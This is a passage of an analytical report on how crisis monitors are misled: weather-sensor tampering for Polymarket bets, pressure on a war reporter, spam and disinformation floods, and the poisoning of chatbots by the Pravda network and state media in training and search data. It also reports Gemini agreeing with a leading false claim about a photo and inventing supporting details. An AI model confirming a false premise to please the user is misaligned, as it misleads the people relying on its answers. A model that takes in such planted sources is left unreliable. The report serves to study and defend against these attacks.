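It happened again nine days later, on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area recorded the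 jump.

The bets on those two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual daily amount bet on Paris temperatures that month. On 6 April, an account less than 30 days old staked $735 on 21°C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. On 15 April, NPR reports, a different account made a profit of $21,398 on a stake of $119. Those odds implied a probability of about 0.6%. The stake was about 20 times the account's usual bet, and the owner later deleted the account.

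Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on the readings and on "physical findings" from one instrument. This evidence makes tampering very likely, but the method is unknown. Members of an online weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. There is no public proof that the winning bettors were involved.

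The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, mainly because it considered that the site advertised illegal gambling. It also complained that the platform had no system for checking users' identities. Polymarket challenged the block in court in August, and 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) notes that people could get around the block by changing a technical setting. There appears to be no public report of an arrest.

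Comparing the thermometer with its neighbours would have exposed both jumps within minutes. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike to Météo-France. But the bets still depended on the same thermometer nine days later, which shows that a check is of little use if nobody acts on a failed reading.

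Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* that it did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets. The bets no longer relied on a suspect instrument, but they still depended on one station. Using the median of five stations would make cheating harder, because an adversary would have to falsify readings from at least three.

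In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes how American gamblers in the 1920s offered officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperatures. In St. Louis, they altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspapers. The US Weather Bureau asked newspapers to reject any report with erasures on it. This protected reports on their way to the newspaper, as a digital signature might today, but neither would help if someone had heated the thermometer.

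### Pressure on a war reporter

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, without injuring anyone. Polymarket had a bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. People who had bet against a strike pressed Fabian to rewrite the story to say that only fragments had fallen.

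Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, recounts how polite requests for a correction turned into death threats. One person claimed to have $900,000 at stake and gave details about Fabian's family. Another bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the story. Someone circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

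Fabian had good evidence for the original report, including footage of a large explosion and verbal confirmation from the army. But in The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), Fabian said that giving in had been tempting because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. Many reports that a crisis monitor collects are similarly minor. A reporter who would never invent a massacre might agree to soften one line about a missile that hurt nobody, and a monitor that tracked missile strikes would then miss one.

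The dispute also shows how delay can make manipulation more attractive. The Washington Post calculated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March. Bettors added another $7 million while the result was in dispute, which gave them more to gain from manipulation. Holders of a cryptocurrency token decide disputed bets by vote, so the delay also gave bettors more time to pressure the reporter and mislead the voters.

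### What waiting costs

Waiting would still have prevented most of the damage in the three tampering cases. AP corrected its tweet in under five minutes, the Myrnohrad edit was gone by the next morning, and Météo-France could inspect its station within days. Whether a monitor can afford to wait depends on what its users will do with the alert. Let p be the probability that a report is true, d the share of false reports that the wait would expose, F the cost of acting on a false report and L the loss from acting late on a true one. Waiting is worthwhile when

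$$(1-p)\,d\,F > p\,L$$

Suppose a report is as likely to be true as false, and a five-minute wait would expose 90% of false ones. Waiting is then worthwhile only if acting late on a true report does less than 90% as much harm as acting on a false one. An investor who will hold shares for years can easily wait five minutes. Guards who hear that there is a bomb in a building should start moving people out, because a needless evacuation does far less harm than a late one.

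The same reading can also serve people with very different needs. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport station's data for take-offs and landings, and that an error could be dangerous. Pilots and controllers need current readings, whereas a bet on the day's highest temperature could be settled a week later, using a checked figure. The weather service can meet both needs by publishing readings immediately, marked as provisional, and issuing a checked record later. The US Weather Bureau faced a similar problem in 1929, when its New Orleans office was rumoured to have stopped issuing hourly temperatures because of gambling. The bureau's chief said that it could not very well withhold such important information from the public.

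A crisis monitor is usually in the pilots' position. It can label an alert as single-source and send it to a duty officer immediately, while it looks for a second source before warning the public. But even a short wait can be dangerous when the first sign of a threat is local. If gas leaks from a chemical plant, the nearest sensor may be the only one to detect it for several minutes. A rule that would have rejected the Paris readings because no neighbouring station recorded anything similar would also delay that sensor's warning to the people closest to the leak.

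## Flooding in a crisis: spam over protests, AI-made war footage and overloaded fact-checkers

A monitor's staff need time to look for a second source, and they can run out of it if enough material arrives at once. Flooding can bury a real event under unrelated posts or keep fact-checkers busy with fabricated reports. It can also be unintentional.

### Posts that change the subject

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. In them, government employees reported the social media posts they had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50 cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of the posts for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic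 Distraction* (2017). The posts came from more than 200 government offices, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post.

King and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the full set of posts was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary martyrs. They read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with the government's critics, though journalists and scholars had mostly assumed that these writers did.

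The posts came in bursts, some straight after unrest. When riots broke out in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the district office sent an email about them at 5:30 pm that day. By 8 pm it had reported hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2014. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at a spring festival for the dead. Officials watch for protests then, so the burst could have been meant as a distraction, but it could also have been ordinary holiday propaganda.

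To estimate the national total, the researchers looked for accounts that had engaged with the district government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. They found 1,031, of which 202, or about 20%, appeared in the leak. They assumed that the leak contained the same share of the posts. Since it included 30,215 posts from one year, they estimated that the district had about 154,000, or 0.53 per internet user. They then scaled this up to the province and the country, and estimated that there were 448 million posts nationally in 2013.

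To test their method of finding accounts, the researchers messaged some of the owners, praising a post and asking whether the writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government commenters and 19% of other users. This is good evidence that they had found the right accounts, but the total depends on one district being typical of China. The calculation also uses two figures for the province's internet users, about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million in the next. Using the same figure in both would reduce the total to about 328 million.

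Even 448 million posts would hide little if the government spread them evenly. By the paper's figures, 212 million of them went to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts that year, so roughly 1 in 380 posts on those sites came from the government. The paper gives 1 in 178, which would be right only if all 448 million had gone to commercial sites. Any effect must come from concentrating posts at particular moments, and King and colleagues could not measure how much these bursts distracted anyone.

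A monitor that searches for words such as "riot" would skip a post about martyrs. One that follows the fastest-growing topics, or the share of posts that mention unrest, could miss a riot if there were enough such posts, just as articles about football clubs could hide attacks from a monitor using GDELT. Fact-checking would not help, because a patriotic slogan needn't contain a false statement.

### The spam over China's protests in 2022

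On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many blamed China's strict Covid rules for obstructing escape and rescue, and protests spread to other cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found mostly advertisements for escorts, pornography and gambling. An analyst who posts as Air-Moving Device estimated that spam made up over 95% of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, according to SFist's *After layoffs and resignations on trust safety team Twitter faces challenge* (2022).

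Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that the analyst's data pointed to an "intentional attack" to make the protests less visible, ABC17 News reported. By the end of that week he was less certain, according to Semafor's *Twitter’s Chinese sex bots may just be sex bots*.

David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, then compared several runs of the same search for tweets naming any of 39 Chinese cities in *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*. On 29 November, the search showed a sharp rise over the previous two days, as one would expect from a campaign against the protests. When Thiel searched the same dates again on 8 December, the peak on 28 November had shrunk by almost half. A search on 4 December showed another surge over the previous two days, larger than the November peaks, although the protests had mostly ended.

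Thiel's explanation is that Twitter took several days to find and delete spam, so the most recent days look the worst in any search of past tweets. A search going back to 15 November found plenty of the same spam before the fire. The Atlantic Council's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (DFRLab, 2024) still found over 1,000 spam accounts in searches for Chinese cities in May 2024. The spam therefore looks more like a lasting advertising business than a response to one week of protests.

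Thiel found no evidence that the Chinese government was behind the spam, and argued that a censor would have targeted protest slogans instead of city names. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the repeated searches. Someone abroad who has just heard of trouble in Shanghai will search for "Shanghai" before learning any slogans, so a censor could reasonably start with city names.

Whatever its purpose, the spam drowned out posts about the protests, as Thiel accepts, and a monitor that relied on those searches could have missed them. Escort advertisements are fairly easy to filter out. The mistake in the first analysis is harder to avoid, because a monitor that compares today's posts with last week's archive, after spam has been removed from it, will detect a surge almost every day. To avoid this, the monitor has to save posts as they arrive and compare today's posts with those saved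 copies.

### Fabricated footage of false and real events

On 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-made. One account that shared it had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to the news agency Bloomberg. US share prices dipped, then recovered once the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The dip was much smaller than the one that followed a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account ten years earlier.

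In March 2022, a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. CREST describes the video as crude and notes that Zelensky quickly exposed it. Like the White House tweet, it failed because many reliable people could check the claim within minutes.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iranian state media released what looked like security-camera video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. As WITNESS staff recount in their Reuters Institute article, some fact-checkers matched the buildings, worked out where the explosions had happened and declared the video genuine. Specialists in AI detection noticed blurring around parts of the picture and said that the blast moved people and motorcycles unnaturally. Whether the video is genuine remains unresolved, although nobody disputes that the strikes happened and killed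 civilians.

A monitor that only checked whether a strike had hit the street would be right either way, but one that used the video to count casualties or identify the weapon might be wrong. Matching the buildings shows that the place exists, but a forger can add a crater to a real picture of the street.

Other producers of war footage seem to want mainly an audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with synthetic presenters and AI-made pictures. They copy the look of real news and occasionally report events that never happened, such as destruction reported by the channel Expert News. Such a channel could earn a good rating for accuracy by repeating real news most of the time.

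A large audience is not a sign of reliability, and part of it may be fake. In one test campaign, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, €252 bought 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments.

### Asking a chatbot whether footage is real

Many people now ask a chatbot about suspicious pictures, and a monitor could easily do the same automatically. WITNESS tested chatbots on several fakes besides the Times Square and Kut pictures. Its staff showed ChatGPT an AI-made video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested two crossings where the video might have been filmed. They also added an Arabic sign and military uniforms to a photograph of a flood rescue in Spain, and Gemini identified the scene as the aftermath of Morocco's 2023 earthquake.

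Chatbots also misidentified genuine pictures. Grok, the chatbot on X, attributed 2025 photographs of National Guard troops in Los Angeles to the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. An error like this could lead a monitor to miss a crisis by discarding a current picture as an old one. WITNESS points out that searching for earlier copies of the photographs would have corrected Grok's mistake.

The most worrying result for automated monitoring involved a real photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when asked a neutral question. When the user said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and made up supporting details. Monitoring software may well ask a leading question like this by default, since its job is to check whether a claim matches a picture. It would be safer to ask the model what the picture shows before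 giving it the claim, and then compare the two.

These examples show how chatbots can go wrong but not how often. To measure error rates, testers would need a large mixture of real and fake footage, with neutral and leading questions about each item, and would have to ask each question several times because the answers vary. They would have to count real footage called fake as well as fake footage called real, since a chatbot that called everything fake would catch every forgery. Results can also change quickly. WITNESS's later tests of one picture from Gaza produced better answers.

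### Operation Overload

Since at least August 2023, a pro-Russian campaign has sent fabricated stories to the people whose job is to expose them. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies disinformation, and its partner Reset Tech named it Operation Overload. Others call it Matryoshka or Storm-1679.

For the first *Operation Overload* report, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) collected 221 emails sent to 20 organisations. The senders posed as concerned citizens, used Gmail accounts and asked the recipient to check a story. They wrote from Monday to Friday and stopped for the main Western public holidays, which suggests that they were doing it as a job.

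A typical fake appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites, including some in the Pravda network. Accounts on X then spread it and tagged newsrooms and fact-checkers, more than 800 organisations in all. The emails came last and linked to the earlier posts. By then, a fact-checker who searched for the story might find a video with a broadcaster's logo, a photograph of graffiti and a screenshot of an article that appeared to support one another. Atanasova and colleagues call this "content amalgamation". It creates false corroboration, because the same campaign made or spread every item.

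Some of the fakes were literal false alarms. Before Germany's election in February 2025, posts impersonating the CIA, Mossad and other intelligence agencies warned of terrorist attacks at polling stations, according to *Stolen voices* (2025) by ISD, an organisation that researches extremism and disinformation.

The second report, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), drew on a much larger dataset. According to the report, the campaign sent about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations from January to September 2024, some of them from a home internet address in Russia. The third report in the series counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. This email count covers only those that the researchers recorded, so the lower number does not mean that the campaign had shrunk.

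The campaign was still active in the summer of 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, with Julia Smirnova, 2026) counted 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August. The videos made false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder and fraud.

### Has it overloaded anyone?

Atanasova and colleagues judged the campaign's impact to be high. They found 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media about a sample of about 50 fakes, including dozens on some of the stories. Much of this work was duplicated, and it also publicised the fakes. When the German newsroom CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see its work.

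ISD found much less effect on the public. Of 135 items posted in early 2025, only one attracted many real viewers, a video falsely claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) reports that in the next quarter X removed 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20%, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed over 90%. ISD recommended that researchers report on the campaign only if it gained a real audience, changed its tactics or revealed useful patterns.

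The 2026 Swedish election produced similar evidence. On 18 August the campaign posted at least six videos, each imitating a different news organisation, including ones from Sweden, Germany and Poland. Nazari and Smirnova suggest in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that this choice of outlets made the claims look as if media in several countries had confirmed them. Individual posts showed 133,000 to 211,000 views, but they attribute much of this to fake accounts. X first refused to remove the videos, then took them down six days after they were posted.

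Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, because a fake that no voter sees can still waste hours of a fact-checker's time. However, the average recipient in the second report got about 280 emails in nine months, or roughly one a day, which is a nuisance but hardly enough to stop a newsroom from working.

In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe describe it similarly. A Croatian team thought the first few emails were genuine enquiries. A fact-checker in Montenegro regretted every wasted minute, but the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's overall work. Once organisations had warned one another, they learned to recognise and ignore the messages.

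None of these studies measured the hours lost or counted real stories that fact-checkers missed. The campaign probably wasted a fair amount of work in its first year, but much less among people who had been warned. Ignoring the emails is also risky, because a real witness might write from an unknown Gmail address and link to a Telegram video.

### What a larger flood would do

Flooding can quickly overwhelm a small team, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a monitor's staff can check 100 reports a day and normally receive 80, all genuine. An adversary then adds 400 planted reports a day that look just the same. The staff can now check only 100 of 480, so each genuine report has about a 21% chance of being checked that day, and on average 63 of the 80 go unchecked. If the staff keep the unchecked reports for later, the backlog grows by 380 a day and reaches 38 days of work after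 ten days.

The usual response is *triage*, a quick sort that decides what deserves a full check. Let C be the number of checks a day, G the number of genuine reports and F the number of planted ones. If the sort correctly rejects a share d of the planted reports and wrongly rejects a share f of the genuine ones, the chance that a genuine report gets checked is

$$(1-f)\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{(1-f)G+(1-d)F}\right)$$

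A sort that rejects 90% of planted reports and 5% of genuine ones raises the chance from 21% to 82%. The adversary can undo this gain by sending ten times as many reports. With 4,000 planted reports, 400 get through and the chance falls to 20%. The extra 3,600 reports may cost very little if a language model writes them.

The result also depends on how staff decide which reports to check first. If they start with the most serious claims, the adversary can allege a massacre in every planted report. The emails to fact-checkers in Serbia already used words such as "scandal" and "shock". If staff favour senders they know, new witnesses will wait longest, as they do under most defences against fake accounts.

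Grouping similar reports works well against a repetitive flood. If the 400 planted reports contain only 20 different stories, the staff have 100 items left and can check them all. Organisations can also share results, which helped against Operation Overload because its recipients mostly got identical emails. Neither method works well if a language model wrote different details for each report.

Checking a few randomly chosen rejected reports each day is also worthwhile. It rescues very few reports, but it shows staff whether the sorting process has begun to reject genuine ones.

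### Detectors of fake images

Software that looks for signs of tampering could do part of the sorting. Atanasova and colleagues ran pictures from Operation Overload, many of them of supposed graffiti, through several such programs. The programs found signs of forgery in 28 of the first 37 pictures listed, though the signs were weak in three, and found nothing in the other nine. Some of those nine may be unaltered photographs of real graffiti, which the programs should not flag. The list includes no ordinary genuine pictures for comparison, so it doesn't show how often the programs raise false alarms.

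That rate matters a great deal on a quiet day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If 80 real pictures and one fake arrive, it will flag about four real ones and probably the fake, so a flagged picture is more likely to be real than fake. If 400 fakes arrive with the 80 real pictures, it will flag about 360 fakes and four real ones, so 99% of flagged pictures are fake. Automatically deleting flagged pictures might be tolerable during the flood, but on the quiet day most of the deleted pictures would be good evidence.

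WITNESS warns that public detectors often make mistakes, particularly with blurred or heavily compressed files. Witnesses in a war are likely to send such files. A detector of AI-made images is also not designed to flag a genuine video of an old battle that someone has labelled as today's.

### Signed provenance

Honest sources can also prove where their pictures came from. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to a file. The record can state which camera or program made the picture, when, and what edits followed. The camera or program also computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature against a list of trusted issuers.

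A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. It does not establish that the scene was real, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. It also does not verify the caption.

A missing signature is usually only weak evidence that a video is fake. Most cameras and phones in use do not sign their pictures, and a signature is lost when someone takes a screenshot or sends the file through an app that strips such records. Suppose that 1% of genuine witness videos reach a monitor with a valid signature and no fakes do. By Bayes' rule, a missing signature then multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by 0.99, which barely changes them. A monitor that accepted only signed videos would reject every fake, but it would also reject 99% of genuine witness videos.

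A monitor can infer more from a missing signature if the supposed source normally signs its work. If a broadcaster signed all its videos and 90% reached the monitor with the signature intact, a missing signature would cut the odds that a video was genuine to a tenth of what they were. This would help against Operation Overload's imitations of Euronews and the BBC, although the monitor could also just look for the video on the broadcaster's website.

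Witnesses have no such website, and some have good reason to remove a record that could identify them.

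## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

Some websites that carried Operation Overload's fakes belong to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites with few known readers. Many researchers believe the network publishes mainly for AI systems, which would make it the best-known attempt at LLM grooming. They disagree about how well it works.

### Millions of articles, few readers

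VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network had started in April 2022, and by early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Riddle, an online journal about Russia, notes that almost none of the material is original. The sites bulk-translate and republish material from pro-government Russian blogs and news outlets.

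Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to a traffic estimate in The Decoder, an AI news site. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems. The small readership fits that conclusion, but it would also make sense if the operator's sponsors paid by the article.

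The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 of its internal documents. According to the summary in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками* (2026), the agency planned news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites resembling Wikipedia, all meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias went online before their hosting company blocked them.

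Such material can reach a chatbot through training or through retrieval. A model that learned a false claim in training can repeat it without searching, and correcting the model may require more training. A page found through search can affect answers soon after publication, but whoever runs the search can exclude the site.

Riddle reports that the network's operators work hard to make its pages rank well in searches, and that VIGINUM documented links to them in Wikipedia articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes similar links in Wikipedia, the notes that X users add to misleading posts, and chatbots' answers. A Wikipedia citation could help the network influence chatbots through both training data and search results, because developers train models on Wikipedia and search engines tend to favour pages that other sites link to.

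### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported the results in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of their answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. These percentages match 151, 217 and 82 out of 450 answers, which would be three questions per story for each chatbot.

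In a second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

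Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, five repeated obscure details from Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. NewsGuard's questions, which were also very specific, produced 14 of the 34 citations, the study's own obscure questions produced the other 20, and the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained none. An auditor can therefore raise or lower the citation rate considerably by changing the mix of questions.

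But the questions cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, they would make up only 13% of the 160 answers to those questions. Scoring may account for some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the other study left out, and did not publish a result for each one.

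The 5% figure is not very precise either. It rests on only 13 questions, all in English, and repeating them added little information because three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict each time. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers. Without it the rate would have been about 2%, and with several more chatbots like it, much higher.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions. They add that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy almost everything.

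The first argument is doubtful, because flooding should work best where there is least competition. The second is better evidence of the operator's intentions than of the result, since a site that copies everything will fill many voids without targeting them. The two explanations are also compatible, because mass publication puts a Pravda page online and a search returns it when a data void leaves no better page to find.

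Neither audit can show how much the network has influenced training. In the second audit, 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Those answers may have come from other websites, from training, or from a chatbot accepting what the question implied. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models simply made things up. ISD's own audit in October 2025 found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers, but ISD said that outsiders lack the data to tell whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

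### What later audits found

A chatbot's error rate also depends on how often it refuses to answer. In NewsGuard's wider audits of false claims in the news, the share of replies that spread a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among answered questions, the rise was smaller, from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) cites live web access as the other change that year.

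In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of five leading models. It used 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Miller, who co-wrote the report, gives its main result in *AI Manipulation*: 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the outlet's claims. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) adds that 31% used the claims without mentioning their source and 52% rebutted them. The failure rate is therefore 17% or 48%, depending on whether the 31% count as failures.

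NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run jointly with NewsGuard, of how six chatbots responded to 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Each chatbot answered one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and overall they debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI fell short in one answer, which treated a fake French magazine report as real and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Software that reads only the start of such an answer would record the claim as true.

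The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots. Ordinary search results also left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, so a monitor that replaced a current chatbot with a plain search would not necessarily be safer. In another 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that language also made a difference, with chatbots repeating pro-China false claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English.

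### Data voids in the first hours of a crisis

These audits mostly use claims that fact-checkers have already examined, because auditors need those findings to score the answers, but a monitor often has to judge a claim before anyone has checked it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Those conditions are present in the first hours of many crises.

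Someone who invents an event also creates a data void around it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of a nonexistent Danish F-16 pilot. A search for such a story may return only the original fabrication and copies of it until somebody publishes a denial.

Real events also begin with a data void, which usually closes as reporters arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary publishes 20 articles blaming the wrong side for an explosion, and that a search picks at random from everything on the subject. If only two genuine reports exist in the first hour, about 91% of what the search finds is planted. If there are 500 by the next day, the planted share falls below 4%, so an audit a month later would probably find no problem.

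Alyukov and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives a false answer only when the question is highly specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, but they are routine in crisis monitoring. If a monitor receives a report that a particular village has fallen and searches for confirmation, its query is the kind for which the chatbots cited Pravda sites.

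GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly reported. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. The models differed more in how often they presented the claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

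One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts, with some stating the capture as fact and others reporting no evidence for it. A monitor that asked Mistral only once could have recorded a change in the front line or no change, depending on chance.

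GDI also found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. An audit that counts citations may therefore miss pages that influenced an answer.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users about data voids, pass the warnings on to chatbots, and work with news organisations to fill likely voids in advance. A monitor could use such a warning immediately, by marking an event as unconfirmed when all the reports come from one government. Filling a void in advance is possible for an election or a disputed vaccine, but hardly for an unexpected explosion. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checking articles greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data, but for most crises that will be much too late.

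### Governments that already supply much of the news

A government that controls its country's press can influence AI systems without setting up a network like Pravda. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles by state media in large collections of web text used for training. They count both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets whose editorial line a government controls as state media.

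State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each collection, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. About 60% of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian came from controlled outlets. That category includes the US-funded Radio Free Asia, which the database used in the study reclassified as controlled in 2025. The Uyghur figure therefore does not cover only Chinese government media. In Norwegian Nynorsk the state media share was 7.7%, all of it from independent broadcasters.

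Government-controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. Their share of state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, largely because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers. Independent outlets did this much more often than controlled ones, presumably to protect their work, so a larger share of the remaining news came from controlled outlets.

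Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had annexed it. A system that chose its wording by counting articles would adopt the Russian version, which is an example of narrative capture.

The researchers also tested the effect of retrieval by giving four models state media articles and asking 720 questions about which country owned a disputed territory. They then compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. Agreement fell in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and source, stayed the same in 6 and rose in 2. When the models saw only one claimant's media, their answers tended to shift towards that country's claims. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but produced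 the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A system that draws on every side's official accounts therefore still needs a source independent of the parties. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and newer models may weigh such sources better.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether state media influences models through their training. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a widely used training dataset, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on such material. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

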